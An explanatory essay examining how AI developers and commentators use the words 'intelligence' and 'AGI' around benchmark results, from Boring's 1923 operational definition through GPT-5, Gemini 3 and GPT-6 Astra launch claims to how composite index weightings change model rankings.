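# How AI developers use the word "intelligence" after choosing their benchmarks

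## Measuring intelligence before defining it

AI developers test each new model on a set of benchmarks, publish the scores, and usually describe the result as a gain in intelligence. They seldom say what they mean by the word. Some do offer a definition, often one from older work in psychology or computer science, and often after they have picked the tests. An after-the-fact definition is one that someone attaches to a measurement after choosing the test or seeing the scores.

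Google's April 2026 post *Gemma 4*, which introduced a family of models anyone can download, follows the usual pattern. It called them Google's "most intelligent open models to date" and claimed an unprecedented level of "intelligence-per-parameter", but did not define intelligence. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough gauge of its size.) The main evidence came from Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The larger Gemma models ranked third and sixth among open models there, ahead of some rivals twenty times their size. Taken literally, intelligence-per-parameter is a rating computed from votes, divided by a parameter count, so it measures how popular a model's answers are relative to its size.

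SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) also presented the company's "smartest model" above a chart of coding scores, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* put "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" beside a list of test results. These models can do far more than those of a few years ago, and the scores reflect that, but it is less clear what the word "intelligent" adds to the scores.

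### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI models. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard even for other scientists. The score is the percentage a model gets right. Arena is a benchmark only in a looser sense, because its visitors supply their own prompts. A benchmark suite is the group of benchmarks whose results a developer reports together for one model.

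A construct is a property that people cannot observe directly and must infer from behaviour. For example, a teacher infers a pupil's reading comprehension from the pupil's answers about a passage. Reasoning ability and intelligence are also constructs.

An operational definition identifies a property with the procedure for measuring it. A licensing office uses one when it treats "able to drive" as "passed the driving test". The physicist Percy Bridgman was the first to explain the approach at length, in the 1920s, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it became very influential in psychology, even though Bridgman probably never meant it as a general theory of meaning. It appealed to psychologists for practical reasons. Stanley Smith Stevens, whose 1935 campaign is the subject of *Measuring Minds*, wanted his colleagues to define words like "sensation" and "consciousness"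 by public procedures so that they would stop misunderstanding each other.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Long before the term existed, the journalist Walter Lippmann illustrated the idea in *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922). He asked readers to imagine a committee of sports authorities told to devise a test of athletic ability. The test could take no more than an hour, and it had to measure the capacity of all men everywhere for their whole athletic careers. The committee might settle on a sprint and a high jump, which would both yield exact numbers. The evidence that those numbers measure athletic capacity would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from following the same men into football, boxing and golf and seeing who did well.

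### Three claims in one announcement

Announcements of new models often make claims about a score, an ability and intelligence without distinguishing between them. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), Google's launch post for the model, reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 91.9% on GPQA Diamond. It says that this score, along with one on another difficult exam, demonstrates "PhD-level reasoning". In the same post, Pichai, Google's chief executive, introduces Gemini 3 as "our most intelligent model".

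Checking the score claim requires the questions, the model and a record of how Google ran the test. The ability claim requires evidence of construct validity, which means showing that the questions call for reasoning, that the model did not simply recall answers from its training data, and that it shows the same ability on problems outside the benchmark. "PhD-level" is a stronger claim still, because GPQA Diamond supplies the questions and four possible answers to each, while a doctoral student has to find a question worth asking and work on it for years.

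Whether one model is more intelligent than another depends on how much weight each ability gets. If one model is better at science questions and another at repairing software, even accurate scores and ability claims don't establish which is more intelligent. Gemini 3 Pro is easier to compare with its predecessor. Google reported that it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on every major benchmark, so it ranks higher however those benchmarks are weighted. No weighting can show whether the benchmarks cover what a reader means by intelligence.

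Someone could even accept that a score is accurate and reflects a real ability, but still not call that ability intelligence. *Defining Intelligence*, published by the Mensa Foundation, ties intelligence in both people and machines to success with novel goals. On this account, current ways of training and testing AI are likely to produce "artificial achievement or expertise" instead. A high score on a familiar kind of exam would then show achievement rather than intelligence, even if the exam was difficult.

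### Boring's starting point

The best-known case of measuring intelligence before defining it dates from the First World War, when the US Army tested its recruits. This was the first widespread use of intelligence tests, and History Matters describes the public argument that followed about their validity and what they implied for American democracy. Lippmann attacked the tests in a series of essays in the *New Republic*. In *The Mystery of the "A" Men* (1922), he warned that people easily mistake the test for something like a foot rule or a pair of scales because its results are numbers.

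The following year, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring published *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) in the same magazine. He began by observing that people differ a great deal in their scores, that an adult who repeats a test gets roughly the same result, and that a different test puts a group of people in approximately the same order. He concluded that intelligence, as something measurable, must "at the start" mean the capacity to do well in an intelligence test, or, more briefly, "what the tests test".

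The definition gave Boring a fixed point of reference. Two psychologists who disagreed about the essence of intelligence could still agree on what a score referred to, then use statistical correlation to find how it related to other things, such as success in a trade. The narrow definition also helped Boring rebut some wild conclusions. Newspapers had been alarmed by the army's finding that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen. Boring answered that one measured capacity stops growing at about that age, just as height stops at about twenty, while skill and knowledge presumably keep accumulating throughout adulthood. He used the definition to limit the word "intelligence" to what the scores measured, whereas AI launch posts usually use the word to suggest more than the scores measure.

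Boring admitted that his definition was much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" and that psychologists would have done better to pick a technical term, but "the damage is done", he wrote. He saw nothing odd in the army having competent surgeons who scored low, because surgical skill was different from tested intelligence.

A strict reader of the definition also cannot call an intelligence test a bad one, because intelligence is whatever the test tests. Two different tests would define two different properties, and Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) note in *On the Measure of a Model* that a consistent operationalist could not use purely empirical measures to show that the two were the same. Boring avoided these problems by applying the definition less strictly. Since the tests agreed with one another fairly well, he treated intelligence as a "common factor" in them (an idea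 that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman), always mixed with special abilities such as arithmetic. By the end of the essay he had gone well beyond "what the tests test" and was comparing intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time.

Boring offered the phrase only as a starting point, "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He would not count the mazes and puzzle boxes that psychologists then used with animals as tests of intelligence in his sense until correlations had established the connection. An AI model differs from a person even more than a rat does, so by the same rule, a test shown to measure intelligence in people would have to be shown to measure it in models too.

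### Seventy definitions, two systems

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes Boring's sentence, without its qualifications, among 70-odd definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter thought that many of the definitions were equivalent despite their different wording. Still, the choice among them matters as soon as someone wants to rank two systems.

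Take an invented pair. Atlas is a large model that can handle ninety out of a hundred kinds of office task. It draws on an enormous store of facts, needs a room full of chips and has not changed since its developers finished training it. Wren runs on a laptop with a thousandth of the computing power. It handles only ten of the hundred kinds of task, but last month it handled four, and it has solved a scheduling problem that defeats every other system, Atlas included. Five definitions from the collection rank them like this:

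| Whose definition | What intelligence is | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | The ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Atlas, with ninety kinds of task to ten |
| V. A. C. Henmon, psychologist | The capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed | Atlas, at least on knowledge possessed |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | The best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals | Wren, which does a ninth as much with a thousandth of the computing power |
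| Roger Schank, AI researcher | Getting better over time | Wren, since Atlas stands still |
| Marvin Minsky, AI researcher | The ability to solve hard problems | Wren, if the scheduling problem sets the standard |

The facts about Atlas and Wren are the same in every row. The essay *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* points out a similar split in everyday speech, where people call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults intelligent for what they can do.

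Legg and Hutter partly answer this by treating learning as implicit in their definition, because a system that can learn will succeed in more environments. Wren's progress would then count in its favour to the extent that it lets Wren do more. But "a wide range" still leaves open which environments to include and how much each should matter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use a very similar definition and conclude that it yields no single scale. They argue that for any formula that turns a system's many abilities into one number, another formula that is about as plausible gives a very different number.

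### Breadth, or something behind it

Some of the disagreement is about what kind of thing intelligence is. Dhar and colleagues separate two views. In the view they call generality, intelligence is nothing more than doing well at a wide range of tasks. In the view they call realism, it is a hidden property that enables a system to do well.

They also write both views down formally. Let *f*(*M*, *t*) be the score of model *M* on task *t*, between 0 and 1, and let *Q* describe how often each kind of task comes up. Breadth is then

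average of *f*(*M*, *t*), over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*.

The hidden-property view adds a quantity *I*(*M*) inside the model, which may consist of several numbers, and for each task a function *g*ₜ that converts this quantity into a score:

average of *g*ₜ(*I*(*M*)), over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*.

If the hidden property exists and produces the scores, then *g*ₜ(*I*(*M*)) equals *f*(*M*, *t*) on every task and the two averages are equal, so a model's average score fits either view. Someone who believes in breadth can expect similar results on further tasks from the same mix, while someone who believes in a hidden property has grounds to expect good results on kinds of task nobody has tried yet, because whatever caused the earlier success is still in the model.

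Dhar and colleagues think evaluators need only breadth, and argue for this partly with a story about three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three games and gets a flexible robot. The second decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a quantity of "athletic intelligence" from which skill at every game would follow, but finds that no such quantity can satisfy the sports' conflicting demands. The story shows that someone can pursue breadth without believing in a hidden property. It is weaker evidence against the property because it assumes that the sports conflict, and the third engineer might have done quite well with tennis, badminton and squash.

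Psychologists have the same dispute about human intelligence. *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014) defends Boring's view using the mutualism model, in which mental abilities strengthen one another as they develop and so rise together without a common cause. If that model is correct, the total on an intelligence test is only a weighted sum of the items, and choosing one such sum over another is a practical matter that depends mainly on what each predicts.

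AI developers use "intelligence" to mean both breadth of ability and a hidden property, sometimes within one document. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by breadth, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". The Gemini 3 post also starts with breadth, listing many results on science questions, mathematics, images, video and factual accuracy. Further down, Hassabis and colleagues introduce a new tool for programmers with the phrase "As model intelligence accelerates with Gemini 3". Here intelligence is a quantity inside the model that can speed up and make new products possible, and the only evidence for it is the same results.

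## How score tables become claims about intelligence and AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it gave an unusual amount of detail about its tests. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) calls the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models" in its second sentence, well before any of that detail. Most of the scores are much further down the page, below passages on coding, poetry and health advice.

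The link between the word and the numbers is a single sentence in the part on evaluations. OpenAI wrote there that GPT-5 was "much smarter across the board, as reflected by" its results on benchmarks, and gave five main scores:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Solve problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, without tools | 94.6% |
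| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software | 74.9% |
| Aider Polyglot | Edit code in several programming languages | 88% |
| MMMU | Answer college-level questions that include images | 84.2% |
| HealthBench Hard | Answer difficult health questions, which OpenAI grades by criteria from doctors | 46.2% |

"As reflected by" implies that the scores are signs of an underlying property, which is the hidden-property view of intelligence. OpenAI had no separate evidence for such a property, but it did have evidence that GPT-5 was more useful. On prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT traffic, with web search switched on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of the earlier GPT-4o. Outside experts also compared two versions of GPT-5 on more than a thousand practical problems, and 68% of the time they preferred the version that reasons for longer.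 These results are more informative than the word "smarter" to someone deciding whether to pay for the model.

### The small print

A score also depends on how the developer ran the test. OpenAI ran all its models at high "reasoning effort", a setting that lets a model work for longer before it answers, and acknowledged that this was the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. On SWE-bench Verified, it used only 477 of the 500 tasks, the ones it had validated on its own computers. GPT-5 would have scored about 71% if it had failed all 23 omitted tasks, and about 76% if it had solved them all. That range hardly matters in a comparison with a much older model, but the scores of leading models from rival companies often differ by less.

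OpenAI also changed the grader on MultiChallenge, a test of how well models follow instructions over a long conversation. The usual grader is an AI model, GPT-4o, and OpenAI found that it often graded answers incorrectly. The change probably made OpenAI's score more accurate, but harder to compare with the scores other developers got using GPT-4o.

None of the small print defines intelligence. OpenAI's announcement opened by promising "expert-level intelligence" and later said that GPT-5 pro, the version that thinks for longer, was the best of the family on several "intelligence benchmarks", including the science questions of GPQA. In a passage about flattery and emojis, it compared using GPT-5 to chatting with a friend who has "PhD‑level intelligence". *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025), OpenAI's companion announcement for business customers, called the model a step towards "placing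 intelligence at the center of every business", where the word seems to mean the product.

Without a definition of intelligence, it is hard to tell which improvements count as part of the leap in intelligence. OpenAI removed the charts from a benchmark of questions about scientific charts and found that its older model o3 answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Noticing that a question is unanswerable could well count as intelligence, but OpenAI listed this result under honesty.

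The same announcement uses a term that OpenAI did define, "High" biological capability. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches this threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this, but applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. Readers can therefore see what the label means and how far the evidence fell short of it.

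Google's Gemini 3 announcement that November had much the same layout as the one for GPT-5, with the superlative at the top and the scores beneath it.

### A new set of tests

Thirteen months after GPT-5, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Its results include none of the five benchmarks in the table above. The most likely reason in most cases is saturation, which means that leading models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. A model that averages 94.6% on the 2025 AIME, for example, misses fewer than two of the 30 problems on average. HealthBench Hard was not saturated, since GPT-5 had scored less than half, but OpenAI has moved to a newer version, HealthBench Professional.

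It makes sense to drop a benchmark that every leading model passes, but doing so makes progress harder to follow from one launch to the next. GPQA appears in both announcements, and the score rose from 88.4% for GPT-5 pro to 96.0% for Astra, a difference of about 15 questions out of 198. That gain looks small, but Astra had also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, when the best previous bound was 240. Newer benchmarks make the improvement look much larger, partly because developers choose tests on which models can still improve, so the apparent size of a leap in intelligence depends a good deal on how old the tests are.

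OpenAI again disclosed its settings. Each of Astra's scores is its best at any level of reasoning effort, and some comparisons can only be understood with a footnote. On a test of recent flaws in the Chrome browser, Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. OpenAI explained that a limit on the number of turns had held Sol back and that Sol scored 11.5% under looser limits, which reduces Astra's result from seven times Sol's to a little over three times. OpenAI also left out scores for two models from its rival Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, on three biology and chemistry tests because the models refused most of the questions. A refusal may be a safety choice, so we can't tell from the missing scores how much biology the models know.

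OpenAI's own scores don't clearly establish that Astra is the most intelligent model in the world. Astra beats its predecessor, Sol, on every test with a score for both, so it ranks above Sol however the tests are weighted, as Gemini 3 Pro does with its own predecessor. The comparison with Claude Fable 5.1 is less clear-cut. Excluding safety tests, OpenAI printed scores for both models in sixteen rows, and Astra leads in fourteen. It trails on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the only row with "intelligence" in its name, where it comes fourth of six.

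The index combines several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis, which compiles it, reported its own results the same day in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), putting Astra level with Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. It also gave Fable 5.1 the top score, 70, on its index of coding agents. OpenAI's table has a dash in place of that score, perhaps because the result came too late to include. Neither a single index nor a count of rows that OpenAI picked can settle which model is most intelligent.

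### "AGI has arrived"

The claims about AGI came from people rather than from the score tables. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that people might eventually see Astra as the arrival of AGI, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

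Three days later, on September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that Huang credited Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it. Huang also promised in the post that 400,000 more chips were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) contrasted his post with the call for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns that OpenAI's chief scientist was making the same day.

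Huang had a commercial interest in the announcement, though it could still be true. A bigger problem is that he has used several standards for AGI. In 2024 he said machines might reach AGI within five years if it meant passing nearly every exam that people take. In March 2026 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that AGI was already here, judging roughly by whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company. TechSpot (2026) recalled that he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. In September he cited Astra as evidence but gave no standard.

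Brockman's wording is harder to test than Huang's. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "When has AGI really arrived?"), distinguishes "Astra is AGI" from "we have entered the AGI era". Anyone who makes the first claim needs to explain which definition they used and which independent tests the model passed. The second is a judgement about a period of history, which no result from one model could refute. 吴 adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained shortly before the launch that AGI was an extremely vague term.

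OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In its 2025 GPT-5 announcement, OpenAI reported that the model matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases on an internal benchmark of professional tasks from more than 40 occupations. This was the right kind of evidence for that definition, but the result fell some way short of the threshold, and the benchmark tested tasks rather than whole jobs. At the time, Altman called GPT-5 only "a significant step along our path to AGI" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5, a new flagship AI model*, 2025).

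OpenAI reported Astra's results on many tests of professional work but not on GDPval, its benchmark of economically valuable tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* listed the missing result as one reason to doubt how much the launch proved. Nearly two months later, the news site EconoTimes (2026) still considered it an open question whether Astra met the standard in OpenAI's charter.

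OpenAI treated cybersecurity differently in the same launch. It had a written threshold for "Critical" capability, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It tested Astra on existing benchmarks, built a new one from recent flaws in case Astra had seen the older ones in training, and brought in experts to try it on hardened systems. OpenAI then declared that Astra had crossed the threshold. Critics can dispute any part of this because OpenAI explained what it meant by "Critical" and what it had found.

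### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Since there was no stated claim to check, the society gathered the tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over the decades and looked for public evidence of how Astra would do on each, without running new tests.

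The proposals include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation, and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by making something its designers cannot explain. Nils Nilsson's employment test checks whether a machine can do people's jobs. The coffee test, often attributed to Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, so the machine needs a body. The society also looked at measures of how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own, and at research on robotics, video games and self-driving cars.

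The society concluded that Astra's results were evidence on several of the dimensions that researchers have proposed, but that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Within days of the AGI statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The society pointed out that what two systems achieve together is not necessarily something either can do alone.

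Astra's scores in the comparison range widely:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work on a computer | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard academic questions | 57.2% |
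| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |

吴's essay attributes the spread in scores to the kind of task, arguing that Astra excels where the rules are clear and the answers checkable but still fails often in long, ambiguous workflows. That may well be right, but the percentages can't establish it because the benchmarks have no common scale. Astra's lowest score here, 41.4% on AutomationBench, is also the highest on that benchmark in OpenAI's table, more than double Sol's 18.1%. Without knowing how office workers would score on the same tasks, nobody can say whether 41.4% is below human level.

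The strongest single result for the AGI claim was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (the software around a model during a test). But Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quoted the benchmark's makers as "not claiming that it is AGI". The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the magazine that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because it is meant to be general.

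### Choosing the definition last

If there is no single test, people have to choose among many, and it matters when they choose. Suppose that ten definitions of AGI are in circulation and that a new model has a 20% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. The chance that it meets none is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

So the model has about an 89% chance of meeting at least one definition. With the same model and scores, someone who chose a definition after seeing the results could announce AGI nearly nine times in ten, compared with one time in five for someone who committed to one definition in advance.

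The late announcement is also a poor guide to how good the model is. A weaker model with only a 10% chance of meeting each definition still has a 65% chance of meeting at least one. The stronger model is twice as likely to meet any definition fixed in advance, but when the definition is chosen last, its chance of success is 89%, compared with 65% for the weaker model.

Real definitions overlap, which lowers the 89% figure. A system that can do most office jobs can probably pass most exams too. If the ten definitions amounted to only three independent ones, the chance of meeting at least one would be 49%, and if meeting one meant meeting them all, it would be 20%. Nobody knows the true chances either, so the 89% is only an illustration. There is also no evidence that Brockman or Huang went through a list of definitions until one fitted. They didn't name a definition, so each listener could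 supply their own.

Published definitions disagree about Astra. Musser found in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that it came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could take on an open-ended range of tasks. He treats generality and level of skill as separate, so he considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, thinks that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet, and that today's models therefore don't qualify. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term "AGI" and speaks of "powerful AI", which he described in a 2024 essay as a system at or above the level of top experts in most important fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run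 as millions of copies.

Critics can also choose a definition of AGI after seeing the scores, and they are even more likely than developers to find one that suits them. If a model has a 20% chance of meeting each of ten independent definitions, its chance of meeting all ten is about one in ten million, so anyone who wants to deny that AGI has arrived will almost always find a definition that the model fails.

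The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, has faced this charge. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but said that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI, despite the benchmark's name. After Huang's post, he objected that it came with "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, quoted that reply and then directed the same complaint at Marcus. He had helped write *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a framework based on the psychology of human abilities, but was now arguing from a list of ten tasks. Forrester thought several of those tasks were closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

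Marcus can partly answer Forrester's objection. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up the ten tasks and set the demanding pass mark of eight before Astra existed, so he could not have invented the standard to exclude it. The objection still has some force, because someone who has endorsed two standards can choose afterwards which one to bring up.

### Vague terms and reasonable standards

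Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has a more sympathetic explanation for this disagreement. He argues that disputes over a vague term grow as one gets close to what it describes. People driving towards the mountains don't argue about whether they have arrived until they reach the foothills. By the same reasoning, nobody needed a precise definition of AGI to see that a chess computer did not qualify, and the quarrel over Astra is a sign of how far AI has come. Altman said something similar in a 2024 interview, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, when he predicted that people would not agree even on the year AGI arrived.

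This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the disagreement makes the word meaningless, but it works best when people agree about what they are measuring. In the foothills, everyone is judging by altitude, so another hour's driving will end the argument. The dispute about AGI is more as if some passengers were judging by altitude and others by snow. A model could take over most office work and still need the entire internet to learn from, and then Agüera y Arcas and Bach would disagree as much as they do now.

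Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks went further in a *Nature* commentary early in 2026, arguing that current systems already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Unlike Brockman and Huang, they begin with a definition. They use a common informal one, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary but think it is enough to have clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* sets out their case at some length, with replies from other philosophers.

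Their main argument is that machines should be judged by the same standard as people. People infer understanding in one another from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and they credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than already exists for language models. On this view, asking more of a machine is a bias in favour of humans. The four answer several objections by applying the same standard. Models learn from far more text than a child hears, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. Models seldom act unless someone asks them to, but the Oracle of Delphi also waited for questions. Models have no bodies, but people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio.

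The philosopher Tim Maudlin answered that it is not a bias to consider how an answer was produced. In principle, an enormous table of ready-made replies could produce everything that an intelligent person might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person gives a good answer, listeners rightly take into account that a human brain produced it, and they know that a machine giving the same answer was built very differently. No actual model works like Maudlin's table, which would have to be larger than the visible universe, but he needs only the principle that the same behaviour can have different causes. That principle is sound, though it doesn't show that a language model resembles the table more than it resembles a person.

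Daniel Story objects that the four define general intelligence by what people can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards people. Controlling a body is one of the things people do, and Story counts it among the core cognitive abilities. The alien on the radio might therefore be highly intelligent and still fail the definition. The four could reply that moving one's limbs is not a cognitive task. That would be reasonable, but it would narrow the word "cognitive" after someone had pointed to a task that the models can't do, so even a definition stated at the outset leaves some choices for later.

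If the *Nature* argument is right, AGI arrived at least seven months before Astra. That would support Huang's claim that AGI exists but undercut the suggestion that the new model, or the chips behind it, produced AGI.

### AGI as a contract term

Little usually depends on who wins these arguments, but for several years a lot of money did. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to use its technology, and those rights originally did not extend to AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, which meant applying the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work". If the board decided that it had, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, could have lost access to OpenAI's later technology.

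In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. This is close to an operational definition, and the companies avoided the problem of late choice by agreeing on it in advance. But it has very little to do with intelligence, since a mediocre model with a superb advertising business might qualify, while a model that solved famous mathematics problems at a loss would not. The word "capable" also left room for argument, because someone would have to estimate profits that OpenAI had not yet made.

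OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised itself as a more conventional business. According to their joint announcement, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The declaration would also have fewer consequences than before. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, and it could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030, when that access would otherwise expire.

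Microsoft and OpenAI revised their deal further in 2026. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described a rewritten deal that left Microsoft free to compete with OpenAI directly, and *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported in July that Microsoft had given up its exclusive access. OpenAI now sells Astra through Amazon's cloud service as well as Microsoft's. Ending exclusivity would not by itself determine whether the expert panel keeps its role. If the panel still has that role, only a formal declaration by OpenAI would trigger it. Brockman's welcome to the AGI era would not have done so, because he gave a personal opinion and left the decision to users.

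## Combining benchmark scores into a single index

In the table that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the model came fourth of six on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Six days later it shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and by the end of October it was seven points ahead of Fable. Neither model had changed, but Artificial Analysis had replaced several of the tests and changed how they were weighted.

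The simplest index is a weighted average of the scores, like the one Artificial Analysis publishes. The research group Epoch AI instead fits a statistical model to all the scores at once to estimate how capable each AI model is.

### How weights decide a ranking

Suppose two models take three tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 50%, 25% and 25% |
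|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 40 | 63.3 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 60 | 66.7 | 67.5 |

B leads if the three tests count equally, but A leads if the first test counts for half. If the other two tests split the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B when the first test's weight passes three-sevenths, or about 43%.

The scores don't determine which weights are right. A buyer who mainly needs the skill in the first test has a good reason to give it half the weight. *A Definition of AGI* weights its ten groups of abilities equally, but equal weights aren't neutral, because the result depends on how someone has divided up the tests. If a fourth test is added that measures much the same skill as the first, and A again scores 90 and B scores 70, equal weights now put A ahead by 70 to 67.5, the same result as giving the first test half the weight.

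### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index on October 27. Version 5.0.1, which followed in November, improved the grading of one test. The index has nine tests in four categories, each worth 25%:

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Carry out tasks from long business projects | 15% |
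| | AutomationBench-AA | Run office workflows across several business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical work through a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Do scientific research tasks through a command line | 15% |
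| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, and hold back when unsure | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard academic questions | 10% |

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under standard conditions, so its scores are easier to compare than those that developers report for their own models. Its methodology page includes the instructions it gives to models and graders. The page calls the index "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence" but doesn't define intelligence. The launch post for version 5 comes closest to a definition, describing the index as a composite measure of capabilities "across tasks reflecting real-world usage today".

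How much each question affects the index depends on the number of questions in its benchmark as well as the benchmark's published weight. CritPt has 40 problems and AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions. A model that reliably solves one more CritPt physics problem gains a quarter of a point on the index. To gain as much from the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience, it would need 75 more correct answers.

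AA-Briefcase needs a further conversion because its result is an Elo rating, which comes largely from comparing models' work in pairs. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. If it divided by 1,000 instead, the same difference between two models would count twice as much, though the benchmark's official weight would still be 15%. Three AI models judge the comparisons, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which the index also ranks.

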